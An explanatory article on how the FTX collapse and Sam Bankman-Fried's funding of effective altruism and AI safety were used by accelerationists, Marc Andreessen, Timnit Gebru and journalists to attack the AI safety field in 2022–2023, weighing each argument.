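# The FTX Collapse and Accelerationist Attacks on AI Safety, 2022–2023

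## Bankman-Fried's ties to effective altruism and AI safety before November 2022

Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which investors once valued at $32 billion, and said he would give away essentially all of his wealth. By 2022 he was the best-known donor of effective altruism, a movement that had made the dangers of advanced AI one of its main causes. FTX went bankrupt that November with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing, and a year later a jury convicted him of fraud. Opponents of AI safety, the effort to prevent advanced AI from causing catastrophes as severe as human extinction, cited the connection to argue that the field was a cult funded by tainted money. The loudest opponents were the accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible. Some of the ties they cited were close, but others look much smaller once one distinguishes buying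 shares from giving money.

### How effective altruism came to fund AI safety

Effective altruism (EA) uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. It goes back to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued that people who would save a child drowning in front of them should not ignore preventable deaths far away. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of the movement, added that charities achieve very different amounts per dollar, so donors should rank them and pick the best. *Sam Bankman-Fried Has a Savior Complex* (Fisher, 2022) put the cost of saving a life through malaria and worm control at about $2,000, so a million dollars would save 500 people. (The article is a flattering profile published by Sequoia, a venture capital firm and FTX investor, seven weeks before the bankruptcy. It is useful mainly for what Bankman-Fried and his colleagues wanted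 known about themselves.) At that price, a rich donor can do more good than most doctors, which is the reasoning behind "earning to give", the practice of taking a highly paid job in order to donate much of the income.

Effective altruists extended their concern from malaria to AI through longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. *Why Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research* (Kahn, 2022) sets out the reasoning. MacAskill and Toby Ord, another philosopher close to the movement, urged it to value the lives of future people at least as much as those of people alive today. Far more people will probably live in the future than live now, and human extinction would prevent all those lives. On this view, preventing extinction is the greatest good anyone could do. EA donors therefore looked for threats on that scale and settled on pandemics, bioweapons,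 nuclear war, asteroids and AI that does not share human aims. They ranked climate change lower because they thought it unlikely to kill everyone. Advanced AI also attracted them because many in the movement expected it to help solve the world's other problems.

One can object to several steps in this argument, such as giving people who may never exist the same weight as people who do. But someone who thinks AI might kill people alive today has enough reason to worry about it without accepting the whole argument.

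AI safety in this sense differs from AI ethics, which deals with the harms of systems already in use, such as bias, surveillance and labor exploitation. Many in AI ethics would rather spend money and talent on those harms than on a technology that does not yet exist. The split between the two groups predated FTX's collapse. Four days after the bankruptcy, Kahn called it "increasingly entrenched and bitter" and noted that it had become entangled with race and gender, because most prominent AI safety researchers were white men while AI ethics had more women and people of color. Kahn also thought the division made little sense, since both groups want AI systems to do what people intend.

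### From a lunch in 2012 to the Future Fund

Bankman-Fried was a physics student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when he had lunch with MacAskill in 2012. According to Fisher, MacAskill presented earning to give like a business plan, Bankman-Fried replied "Yep. That makes sense," and MacAskill suggested an internship at the trading firm Jane Street. The conversion was less sudden in MacAskill's account, given in Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF/FTX scandal?* (2024). Bankman-Fried's parents leaned toward consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make an act right or wrong, and he was already campaigning for veganism and had discussed career choice on an online forum about utilitarian ethics. MacAskill had good reason by 2024 to play down his role, but he accepted that he was Bankman-Fried's first personal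 contact with the movement and his way into it.

After graduating in 2014, Bankman-Fried joined Jane Street. He said he gave away about half his salary, and Fortune (2022) reported that the money went to animal welfare and to groups that promote EA. Neither account of his early giving mentions AI.

He left Jane Street in 2017 with a job lined up at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity MacAskill had co-founded. Before starting it, he noticed that Bitcoin cost more in Japan and South Korea than in the United States, and he set up a trading firm, Alameda Research, to profit from the difference. Fisher describes how much he relied on the movement. A sympathetic graduate student in Japan opened the necessary bank account. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder much of whose philanthropy has gone to existential risk, provided a large part of a $50 million loan. The first 15 employees all came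 from EA circles, and half the profits went to charities the movement approved of. "Everything was EA to start with," said Nishad Singh, one of those early recruits.

MacAskill recalled that in 2017 a group at Alameda told Bankman-Fried the company would collapse under his leadership and that either he or they had to go. They left, complaining that he was reckless and uninterested in management. Alameda then prospered, and some of those who had left decided they had misjudged him; one kept most of his life savings on FTX. In hindsight the dispute looks like a warning, and MacAskill now treats it as one.

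Bankman-Fried opened FTX in 2019 as a marketplace where customers deposited money and traded cryptocurrencies with one another. Alameda traded for its own profit. He falsely assured customers that FTX kept their deposits safe and that Alameda had no special access to them. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, in *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison* (2024), he had colleagues change FTX's code so that Alameda could withdraw practically unlimited amounts, and the customers' money paid for investments, political donations, real estate and Alameda's debts.

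Bankman-Fried's standing in the movement grew with his wealth. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity that MacAskill also co-founded, had him on its podcast and introduced him as a long-time vegan who slept on a beanbag at the office and still lived with roommates. In early 2021 he told MacAskill that large-scale giving was probably some years off. By the end of that year he had hired Nick Beckstead, a longtime colleague of MacAskill's, to run his foundation, and he planned to give about $100 million over the next year.

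The FTX Future Fund opened in late February 2022. *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) promised at least $100 million that year, and possibly as much as $1 billion, for causes that included the safe development of AI, protection against biological catastrophe, better institutions and economic growth. The fund's team consisted of Beckstead, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and MacAskill, who was an unpaid, part-time adviser. The reasoning was longtermist. Bankman-Fried tweeted at the launch that billions of people are alive today, but "trillions of people" could live great lives in a better world, as Blockworks' *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M* reported. The foundation behind the fund named four donors: Bankman-Fried, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Singh. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried, and the other three pleaded guilty.

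Bankman-Fried had wanted everything to carry the name FTX Foundation. MacAskill thought it unwise to tie a charity to a company, especially a crypto company, and pushed for a separate brand. This led to the name "Future Fund", which gave little protection later.

On November 2, 2022, a leaked balance sheet showed that Alameda depended on tokens almost nobody would buy, as Air Mail's *Lies All the Way Down* (2023) recounted. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits from FTX, which could not pay them. The Future Fund's team resigned on November 10, as Reynolds reported in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022). FTX, Alameda and dozens of affiliates filed for bankruptcy the next day, according to Fortune's *FTX bankruptcy puts charitable donations in doubt* (2022). The authorities arrested Bankman-Fried in December. On November 2, 2023, a New York jury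 convicted him on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2023). Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison on March 28, 2024; his lawyers had asked for five to seven, as Axios' *FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years in prison* (2024) noted. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026. According to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026), the court reasoned that the customers were victims of fraud from the moment he moved their money to Alameda, however strongly he believed he might return it.

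### What the $530 million consisted of

Within weeks of the bankruptcy, the New York Times article *How the Collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's Crypto Empire Has Disrupted A.I.* (2022) reported in its subtitle that Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had spent over $530 million to counter "the dangers of artificial intelligence." According to *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, the total covered money given or promised to over 70 AI-related organizations. The AI company Anthropic accounted for $500 million, or about 94 percent.

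Bankman-Fried led a $580 million round in which Anthropic sold shares to investors. Former OpenAI employees had founded the company both to build powerful AI models and to work out how to keep them under control. Because this was an investment and not a donation, FTX's creditors had an asset after the bankruptcy in the Anthropic shares, which could be sold and could rise or fall in value, whereas money given as grants was gone unless the bankruptcy estate could claw it back from the recipients.

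The purpose of the money also differs. Anthropic used its capital both for safety research and to build the kind of system that worries people in AI safety. Kahn accordingly described Bankman-Fried as a donor both to projects creating very powerful AI and to projects on AI safety, though "donor" is the wrong word for the former. Counting the whole $500 million as spending against the dangers of AI, as the newspaper's subtitle did, is generous to Bankman-Fried and makes AI safety look far more dependent on him than it was. Leaving it out altogether would also be a mistake, since Anthropic's founders had made safety part of the company's purpose.

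Without Anthropic, roughly $30 million remains for all the other organizations, an average of a little over $400,000 each. That matches the $30 million that *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* reports the Future Fund had set aside for AI safety.

The fund's own accounts make the sum credible. In its first public update, from mid-2022, the FTX Future Fund (2022) reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. AI received $20 million of this through 76 grants and investments, less than biological risks ($30 million) or effective altruism itself ($34 million). Kahn reported that the fund had pledged about $160 million across all causes by the autumn. If AI's part had grown to $30 million by then, it made up a little under a fifth of the total. The Anthropic purchase cannot be in these figures, because it was several times larger than everything the fund had committed. The $530 million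 and the $160 million therefore overlap only in the roughly $30 million of AI grants, and the remaining $130 million went to other causes.

Some of the money that the fund filed under effective altruism may have helped AI safety indirectly by bringing in new people. The amount "given or promised" also includes a good deal of money that never arrived. When the fund's team resigned, it said it expected to be unable to honor most of its current grants.

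The money went mostly to small projects. The larger AI grants included $5 million to Ought, a group developing a research assistant based on a language model, $1.5 million for a Cornell University mathematician to work on the theory of alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), and $1.25 million to the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. The smaller awards included up to $490,000 for a nine-week summer course for up to 100 students, $50,000 in prizes for detecting hidden behavior in neural networks, and more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 for student projects, most of them on AI safety.

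### People, ideas and the rest of the field

Most of these AI grants originated with "regrantors" rather than with Bankman-Fried or the fund's staff. The fund had given more than 100 of these people budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars to hand out as they saw fit, subject to a quick check for possible harm and conflicts of interest. They were behind 60 of the 76 AI grants, worth $11 million. The fund hoped they would use their own knowledge and contacts to find projects it would otherwise have missed, and it believed they did. AI had received only 15 percent of the fund's money by mid-2022 but 29 percent of its grants, so regranting connected many students and researchers to FTX, often through a sum smaller than a year's salary.

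Kahn noted that the fund's chief executive and advisers were all prominent in EA. MacAskill, who had brought Bankman-Fried into the movement, helped decide how the fund should divide its money between AI, pandemics and nuclear war. He described their relationship as a working one, with perhaps half a dozen private meetings and no friendship outside work. Anthropic also had links to the movement. Gizmodo's *The Effective Altruists Reportedly Have Their Mojo Back Thanks to AI* pointed out that Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, whom The New York Times has called one of EA's founders.

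The most awkward of the ideas linking Bankman-Fried to effective altruism concerned risk. Fisher wrote that at Jane Street he learned to be indifferent between a certain $50 and a 50 percent chance of $100, because both are worth $50 on average. He applied the same rule to his own life. He saw a secure career as the certain $50, and to do the most good he wanted a path that left him "a coin toss away from going totally bust". After the collapse, people asked whether this reasoning had also helped him excuse fraud. MacAskill replied on Twitter that anyone who had committed fraud had "entirely abandoned the principles" of the movement, and he cited passages in which he and Ord had warned against doing harm now for the sake of a later good. Kahn spotted a weakness in the reply, which was that those passages relied partly on a utilitarian argument that bad publicity would damage the cause more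 than the harm could benefit it. A rule justified that way could fail if the calculation came out differently. This dispute is about how altruists may behave with other people's money, and it has no bearing on whether advanced AI is dangerous.

Large parts of the AI safety field did not depend on FTX for their existence. The fund's grants began in 2022, when the field already had its own researchers, institutions and donors. When the fund invited applications from the public, it hoped to attract founders from outside, but most of the proposals it liked came from people already working in its areas or in the EA community. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, paid for substantial AI safety research through his foundation, Open Philanthropy. Tallinn's money came from Skype, and some of it had gone to Bankman-Fried. Kahn counted Elon Musk and Sam Altman among the technology investors who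 shared similar beliefs about AI with effective altruists without necessarily belonging to the movement. They had co-founded OpenAI in 2015, partly out of concern about AI, four years before FTX opened.

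## How accelerationists used FTX against AI safety

Accelerationists were attacking effective altruism and AI safety more than five months before FTX failed. Their movement, effective accelerationism (e/acc), got its name on Twitter on May 31, 2022, when one of a group of friends joked about having invented a new philosophy and another replied "effective accelerationism". A day later, in tweets collected in Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)*, a user called Beff Jezos described e/acc as the response of machine learning engineers who were fed up with "technocrats and authoritarians" trying to become AI's gatekeepers.

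Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and whom Forbes identified in December 2023. Verdon recalled the movement's origins in a live audio discussion on Twitter in March 2023, which survives in a hurried and possibly inexact transcript, diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). He said that he and his friends had bonded over "ripping on EAs and AI safety" and decided to troll EA because it was popular. Bankman-Fried was still a celebrated billionaire when they chose the name, so the joke was not a response to his disgrace.

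### What e/acc believed about AI and markets

On July 10, Jezos and bayeslord (2022), another pseudonymous founder, published the movement's principles in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They argued from physics that matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture energy and use it up, and that life, intelligence and capitalism all continue this process. On this view, a market is a kind of intelligence that moves resources to whatever is useful to civilization.

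Their case against regulation borrows a theorem from the biologist Ronald Fisher, which they stated as follows: the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. If every member is equally fit, natural selection has nothing to choose between and the average stays put. Jezos and bayeslord reasoned that heavy regulation makes companies and technologies more alike, which leaves the market less to select from and slows progress. They also expected regulators to fail on their own terms, because a regulator works from a simple model of a chaotic system. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* they contrasted their position with that of the "anti-AGI factions of EA". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking.)

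The analogy is incomplete because biological fitness means success at leaving descendants, and a product can likewise succeed in a market while harming people who never bought it.

Verdon offered a better argument in a late 2023 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*. He said that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does, so that customers will avoid unreliable systems and developers will compete to make safe ones. He thought this would work faster than regulations, which large companies would help write to shut out smaller rivals. He considered the concentration of AI among a few companies and the government one of the biggest existential risks. Neither founder opposed work on making AI reliable, and bayeslord publicly called it valuable.

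A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a post on the forum LessWrong, thought the two camps differed mainly on whether markets make AI safe by themselves. That seems right, and one donor's fraud could not settle a disagreement that existed before FTX failed.

### What the founders said about Bankman-Fried

Dated e/acc posts about FTX from the months after the bankruptcy are hard to find, perhaps partly because the movement did much of its early talking in live audio sessions. The clearest record is the March 2023 discussion, whose other guests included the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Amjad Masad, who runs the software company Replit.

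Bayeslord told them that the ideology of the "decels" (short for "decelerationists", the movement's insult for people who want to slow AI) had already begun to collapse, and that Bankman-Fried was "a perfect example". Bayeslord said he embodied the ideology's central "decision theoretic fallacy", the hubris of planning for the far future and betting on improbable events. Masad added that effective altruists used to offer "ethics by spreadsheet" for everything and had now retreated to worrying about AGI.

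Bayeslord also accused effective altruists of pretending after FTX failed that they had had little to do with its founder. This was unfair to MacAskill at least. In *A personal statement on FTX*, a Twitter thread he reposted on the EA Forum in November 2022, he wrote that he had trusted Bankman-Fried. He acknowledged that some of the goodwill FTX enjoyed came from its association with ideas he had spent his career promoting, and said he was ashamed if that goodwill had "laundered fraud".

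Another remark by bayeslord suggests that Bankman-Fried mattered to e/acc before his fall. Early in 2022, bayeslord and Verdon had apparently discussed *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In what bayeslord admitted was a loose summary, Bostrom recommended a world government and universal surveillance to keep civilization safe. Bayeslord said such a government began to look plausible as people like Bankman-Fried gained political power. Bayeslord was speaking a year later, after the bankruptcy, and may have remembered Bankman-Fried as more important than he had been at the time. But the remark fits the 2022 tweets about gatekeepers. By this account, the founders first saw him as a rich political opponent. Bayeslord also thought Bankman-Fried's collapse had made EA less threatening, since he could no longer put large sums into Democratic campaigns.

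### Andreessen's essays

Andreessen co-founded the web browser company Netscape and later Andreessen Horowitz, one of Silicon Valley's most influential investment firms. In the March discussion he called himself an "un-ironic accelerationist". He compared AI safety writers to Lenin, a crank whom almost everyone ignored for 25 years until the German government sent him to Russia with a lot of gold. He concluded that people should beware of "scribblers" and of governments that support them.

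Andreessen brought Bankman-Fried into the argument on June 6, 2023, in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay published by his firm, a16z. The essay argued that AI would improve nearly everything people care about and that society was in a moral panic about it. To explain who was behind the panic, Andreessen used an old comparison with Prohibition, which Baptists supported because they sincerely thought alcohol was harmful and bootleggers supported because they could profit from illegal sales. He thought that reform movements contain both kinds of people and that the bootleggers usually win. As an example, he cited the banking reforms after the 2008 financial crisis, which were followed by further growth of the largest banks. He suspected that the bootleggers in AI included companies seeking protection from competition and anyone who received a salary or grant "to foster AI panic".

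Andreessen conceded that attacking people's motives was not enough, and he turned to their arguments. He wrote that AI is mathematics and code, with no evolutionary history of fighting to survive, so it has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will. This misses the usual worry that a system could cause great harm in pursuing an objective people gave it, whether or not it is alive. His complaint that believers in the danger never say what evidence would prove them wrong is fairer, though it also applies to forecasts that AI will save the world.

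He then returned to motives after all. Some who warned about AI wanted credit for the importance of their own work, he suggested, and others were "paid to be doomers". Finally he wrote that "AI risk" had become a cult, one that had attracted fringe characters, some real experts and a number of wealthy donors, "including, until recently, Sam Bankman-Fried". He quoted a definition of millenarianism, the belief in a coming upheaval that will transform the world, and inserted AI bans and airstrikes in brackets to show how well it fitted. (He wrote of an "AI risk cult" and of "doomers", but the phrase "doomer cult" does not appear.)

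That clause is the essay's only mention of Bankman-Fried, and it adds nothing to the comparison with apocalyptic cults. But in June 2023 he was awaiting trial for fraud, so Andreessen did not need to spell out the association with fraud.

Three weeks later, Andreessen explained why he had written the essay. Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*, quoted him as saying that a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington and Brussels and that demands for regulation had gone so far that he "couldn't just let that continue". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked the Senate for regulation in May, and the European Union was working on its AI Act. Andreessen compared the mood to the Salem witch trials and to "COVID hysteria". Shin's account of his reasons does not mention FTX.

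In October 2023 Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which listed "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "risk management" among the ideas he blamed for six decades of demoralization. Bankman-Fried's trial was under way in New York at the time. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* pointed out that witnesses there were describing under oath what happens when a company ignores risk management and ethics for the sake of growth. The article acknowledged that Andreessen's firm had not backed FTX and that he was not endorsing fraud. It also noted that the firm had its own written code of ethics.

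The comparison is guilt by association again, with the sides reversed, when it is used to attack Andreessen. It works better against Verdon's trust in markets. FTX's customers and investors had a strong reason to avoid an unreliable exchange because their own money was at stake, yet they kept using it until it could not pay them. The law held Bankman-Fried liable only afterwards. Relying on liability after the fact may be tolerable when the loss is money, but it doesn't help if an AI system has killed the people who would sue.

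### Motives and money

The most serious version of the argument about motives is that a well-funded cause gives people reasons to go on believing in it, and its good name can help a donor gain trust and influence. This can be true even if not every donor is a crook. Verdon said EA was "the perfect cover to acquire tons of power, and capital", which sometimes corrupts people. FTX supports part of this argument, because Bankman-Fried spent customers' money on political donations while enjoying a reputation for selflessness that MacAskill feared EA had helped create.

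It is much harder to draw conclusions from this about the beliefs of AI safety researchers. By Andreessen's test, a student who took $3,000 from the Future Fund to study AI risk might count as a Bootlegger. But Andreessen ended his essay by saying he and his firm were thrilled to back as many people building AI as they could, and regulation could cost such investors a great deal. If money discredits one side, it discredits both. The companies that build AI are more convincing Bootleggers than the students, since they might gain from rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow, but that suspicion has nothing to do with FTX.

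Nor can a donor's crimes show whether AI is dangerous. If an embezzler pays for malaria research, mosquitoes still carry malaria.

### Failing to foresee the collapse

The economist Tyler Cowen made a better argument within weeks of the bankruptcy, in Marginal Revolution's *A simple point about existential risk* (2022). He observed that hardly anyone at the Future Fund had seen the existential risk to the fund itself, although they could not have been closer to it. He therefore doubted that they could predict such risks in systems "far more complex and also far more distant". Verdon later made a similar argument about people who put a number on the probability of an AI catastrophe, saying that if they could forecast so well, they would be rich from trading stocks.

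Commenters on MacAskill's EA Forum statement disagreed about how much blame the fund deserved. One pointed out that professional traders and investors had also missed the fraud, although they could have saved or made billions by spotting it. Another answered that MacAskill and the fund's staff knew more than the investors about Bankman-Fried's character and the people around him. The early walkout at Alameda supports that answer. A third commenter had asked a friend who traded cryptocurrency about Bankman-Fried in August 2022. The friend replied that Bankman-Fried came across as "a bit evil" and that barely anything separated the exchange from his trading firm. Despite these suspicions, the friend later lost most of his savings on FTX.

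Cowen's argument counts against anyone who claims special foresight, and against the fund leaders' judgment of people. It has less bearing on AI, because Bankman-Fried was hiding what he did, and judging whether a friend is lying takes different skills from judging whether a technical system will behave as intended. Many of those who warned about AI in 2023 also had no part in the fund, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field, and senior figures at Google and Microsoft.

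The Future Fund's staff overlooked a real danger, whereas accelerationists accuse AI safety advocates of seeing dangers that don't exist. If clever people close to a project tend to underestimate how badly it can fail, that is a reason to worry more about AI companies' confidence in their own systems. Cowen's remedy was to invest in talent and good institutions instead of fine-tuned predictions, which is compatible with considerable caution about AI.

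### Ends and means

Bayeslord's "decision theoretic fallacy" seems to refer to how Bankman-Fried thought about risk. Suppose a bet has a 51 percent chance of doubling everything you have and a 49 percent chance of wiping it out. Each round multiplies the expected total by 1.02, so someone who cares only about expected value will keep playing. After ten rounds the expected total is 22 percent higher, but the chance of having anything left is about 1 in 840. A person who reasons this way about doing good may gamble with other people's money, and may also talk himself into stealing it.

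Accelerationists feared the same logic in AI policy. If extinction would prevent trillions of future lives, almost any sacrifice seems justified to make it slightly less likely. Andreessen asked in March 2023 what people would do if they literally believed the world was ending, and answered, "You would do anything." In June he accused believers in AI risk of supporting military strikes on datacenters, even at the risk of nuclear war.

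In his Twitter thread, MacAskill rejected "ends justify the means" reasoning, but he also admitted that he had considered warnings about the misuse of EA ideas speculative and unlikely, and that he was "probably wrong". This is a large concession, because telling people to respect moral limits does not ensure that they will, especially if they also hear that the stakes are astronomical.

Erik Hoel, a writer and critic of the movement, went further in The Intrinsic Perspective's *FTX*, calling Bankman-Fried EA's "Frankenstein's monster", a man who had embraced its hardcore ideals. *Who's at fault for FTX's wrongdoing*, a post on the EA Forum, takes the opposite view. It imagines the fantasy novelist Naomi Novik blaming herself for the fraud because her books had too little about corporate governance. Her friends would tell her that it was not about her, even if Bankman-Fried had claimed to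 be a fan. The comparison suits an AI safety researcher who never dealt with FTX, but not MacAskill, who recruited Bankman-Fried and advised his fund.

Another difficulty for e/acc is that Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk looks more like its own than like that of AI safety. He accepted a high chance of ruin for a large possible gain, while people in AI safety want to avoid ruin even if that means giving up gains. In the March discussion, Verdon granted that acceleration had "more potential for downside" and urged people to "embrace the variance". He also told Fridman that people had a responsibility to the future humans a larger civilization could support, which is close to the longtermist case for preventing extinction. Verdon could answer that thousands of companies taking separate risks are safer than one man staking everything, because the others survive if one fails. That is true as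 long as no AI failure can ruin everyone at once, but the two sides disagree about whether one could.

### ChatGPT and the prospect of regulation

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Attacks on AI safety grew louder in 2023, after both events, so the dates alone cannot show which mattered more.

Most accounts of e/acc's rise emphasize AI rather than FTX. Nadia Asparouhova, in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* (2024), traced it to the public backlash against technology companies in the 2010s and to engineers' resentment at being told that their work was harmful. She wrote that few outsiders cared about AI safety until ChatGPT, after which a niche subculture became the public face of a controversy. Open letters followed in 2023, including one calling for a pause in AI development. Asparouhova did not mention FTX. The Independent likewise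 described the movement's growth in the context of rapid progress in AI and congressional hearings about human extinction. A contributor to *What is up with e/acc*, a LessWrong discussion, attributed the movement's rise to right-wing frustration with moralizing politics and fear that the left would capture AI regulation.

FTX made effective altruism (EA) a more familiar target. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, by the technology critic Molly White, notes that people outside Silicon Valley began to hear of EA as Bankman-Fried rose and fell. They heard of e/acc only later, around the fight over Altman's dismissal from OpenAI in November 2023. So an accelerationist who wanted to discredit AI safety in early 2023 could count on an audience that already connected EA with a fraud.

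The accelerationists made little use of FTX. In late 2023, a month or so after the jury convicted Bankman-Fried, Fridman asked Verdon what had gone wrong with effective altruism. Verdon talked about the movement's influence over governments and the board of OpenAI, and did not mention FTX.

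## How the press and other critics spread the association

Journalists connected FTX with AI research within days. On November 15, 2022, four days after the bankruptcy filing, Kahn called the collapse the biggest AI story of the week. He noted that EA, or at least its belief that AI would lead to utopia or extinction, had a fair number of adherents among researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how advanced AI could go wrong. Kahn reasoned that if EA fell into disrepute, AI safety might suffer too, because the field would have less money and disillusioned students might choose other careers.

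Kahn defended the research and wanted AI safety to survive. He doubted that dangerous AGI was imminent, but he did not want it to arrive with nobody prepared. He also mentioned in a parenthesis that some critics would call EA a cult. His article, published in a business magazine, therefore mentioned both the cult label and the disgraced donor seven months before Andreessen's remark did.

### Gebru's accusation

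The computer scientist Timnit Gebru used the scandal to attack AI safety itself. In 2021 Gebru and several colleagues published a paper on the dangers of ever larger language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text to predict likely sequences of words. Google fired Gebru over the paper, by Gebru's account. In Wired's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022), published the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, Gebru complained that reporters were examining EA because of Bankman-Fried but had written less about its hold on AI research.

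Gebru wrote that effective altruists fear AGI could exterminate humanity but also think it is probably inevitable. So they try to make sure it turns out well, she argued, and their billionaires fund companies that promise to build a beneficial version. OpenAI started with a $1 billion commitment from Musk, the investor Peter Thiel and others. Five years later it released the language model GPT-3, which set off a race to build larger models. These models produced hateful text and disinformation, and Gebru concluded that money spent in the name of safety had made AI more harmful, especially to marginalized people.

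Gebru cited Anthropic's funding, most of which she traced to EA billionaires, including Bankman-Fried. She also cited an AI safety workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, that still advertised the FTX Future Fund as its sponsor two weeks after the fund's team had resigned. The workshop offered $100,000 in best paper awards, more than she had seen in any academic discipline.

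Some effective altruists would concede part of this. McBain (2023), in *Sam Bankman-Fried and the effective altruism delusion*, quoted an EA Forum member who, when asked what the movement had achieved, replied that it had "played a substantial role in founding all three" of the leading AI companies, followed by a crying emoji.

But the claim that EA money drove the race is harder to support. Two of Gebru's own examples of harmful AI came from Meta, which took down the demo of its Galactica model after three days, and Stability AI, which dismissed OpenAI's restrictions on images of faces as "paternalistic". Gebru did not trace either product to EA donors, and ordinary competition explains both well enough. FTX's money came too late to start the race, since GPT-3 appeared in 2020, before Anthropic or the Future Fund existed.

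Some effective altruists took the essay badly. One person who reposted it on the EA Forum proposed a database of "misinformation" about the movement in large news outlets. Another thought this would waste time and make EA look paranoid. A third, more usefully, suggested working on the harms Gebru had raised, such as automated propaganda and the exploitation of the people who label training data.

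### The same facts for opposite ends

AI ethics critics and accelerationists could both point to EA's money, its friends inside AI companies and its most famous donor's crimes. Gebru objected that EA had sped up the building of harmful systems, while Andreessen and the founders of e/acc objected that it funded panic and would slow AI down. Each side can be partly right, because EA donors funded both AI companies and people who wanted to regulate them. FTX's spending on AI fits Gebru's complaint better, since most of it bought shares in Anthropic, which builds powerful models.

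Gebru and Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies existential risk, later put both EA and e/acc under one label, TESCREAL. The letters stand for seven overlapping sets of ideas:

- transhumanism, the wish to transform human beings through technology
- Extropianism, an early and optimistic branch of transhumanism
- singularitarianism, the expectation that machine intelligence will abruptly remake the world
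- cosmism, which looks forward to intelligent life spreading through the universe
- Rationalism, a subculture around LessWrong that tries to rid its thinking of bias
- effective altruism
- longtermism

In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres recalled that the acronym came from practical need. While writing a paper, Torres and Gebru kept having to connect people such as Bostrom to several of these ideologies at once. Gebru was interested in the links between the pursuit of AGI and eugenics.

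Torres applied the label to accelerationists in Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*. Torres wrote that on a five-foot map of ideologies, EA and accelerationism would be about an inch apart, with AI ethics three feet away. Longtermists want to maximize value and accelerationists want to maximize civilization's use of energy, but both hope for a huge population spread across space and expect AGI to help create it. Verdon had said that the two movements "align on quite a few things". Torres also distinguished longtermists, the real opponents of e/acc, from effective altruists in general, which many reporters failed to do. Plenty of effective altruists work on poverty or animal welfare and take little interest in AGI.

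The comparison between accelerationists and AI safety advocates is good intellectual history, but it understates their disagreement. They differ on whether AI is likely to kill everyone and whether governments should restrain it, and those questions matter more to most people alive today than who eventually settles the galaxy. The TESCREAL label also makes guilt by association easier. Bankman-Fried belonged to two of its seven groups, so a critic can connect him with anyone in the other five, even someone who never met him or took his money.

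The ethics critics' main argument did not depend on Bankman-Fried. In *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch said it took long-term risks seriously, but objected that longtermism and EA receive "outsized resources" because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions.

### The pause letter

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited Gebru's 2021 paper, and four of the paper's authors objected. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* argued that the harms of AI "are real and present" and come from the people and companies using it. It also called the institute longtermist.

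Among the institute's donors, reporters focused on Musk. Hendrix (2023), in *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems*, described the institute as "funded and advised by Elon Musk". The Star's copy of an early Reuters story, *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023), called the Musk Foundation the institute's primary funder. Reuters' corrected version, which has the same title, called it "a major" donor and mentioned neither FTX nor EA. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter, and found it "quite hilarious" that people thought Musk was trying to slow a competitor.

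Other reporters focused on ideas. Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* linked the letter to longtermism without mentioning Bankman-Fried. It quoted Torres, who said longtermists had hyped AGI as a savior and were now "freaking out" because companies had believed them.

PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* mixed careful reporting with insinuation about Bankman-Fried. It reported that the Future of Life Institute received €3,531,696 from the Musk Foundation in 2021, more than from any other listed donor. Anyone can check that figure, and it might matter because Musk had co-founded OpenAI and left on bad terms. A few paragraphs later, the article explained longtermism by reminding readers of Bankman-Fried and his collapsed exchange, which it misspelled as "FTC". It offered no evidence that he had funded the letter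 or been involved in it. He and the institute merely shared a philosophy, but the mention invited readers to think less of the institute because of him.

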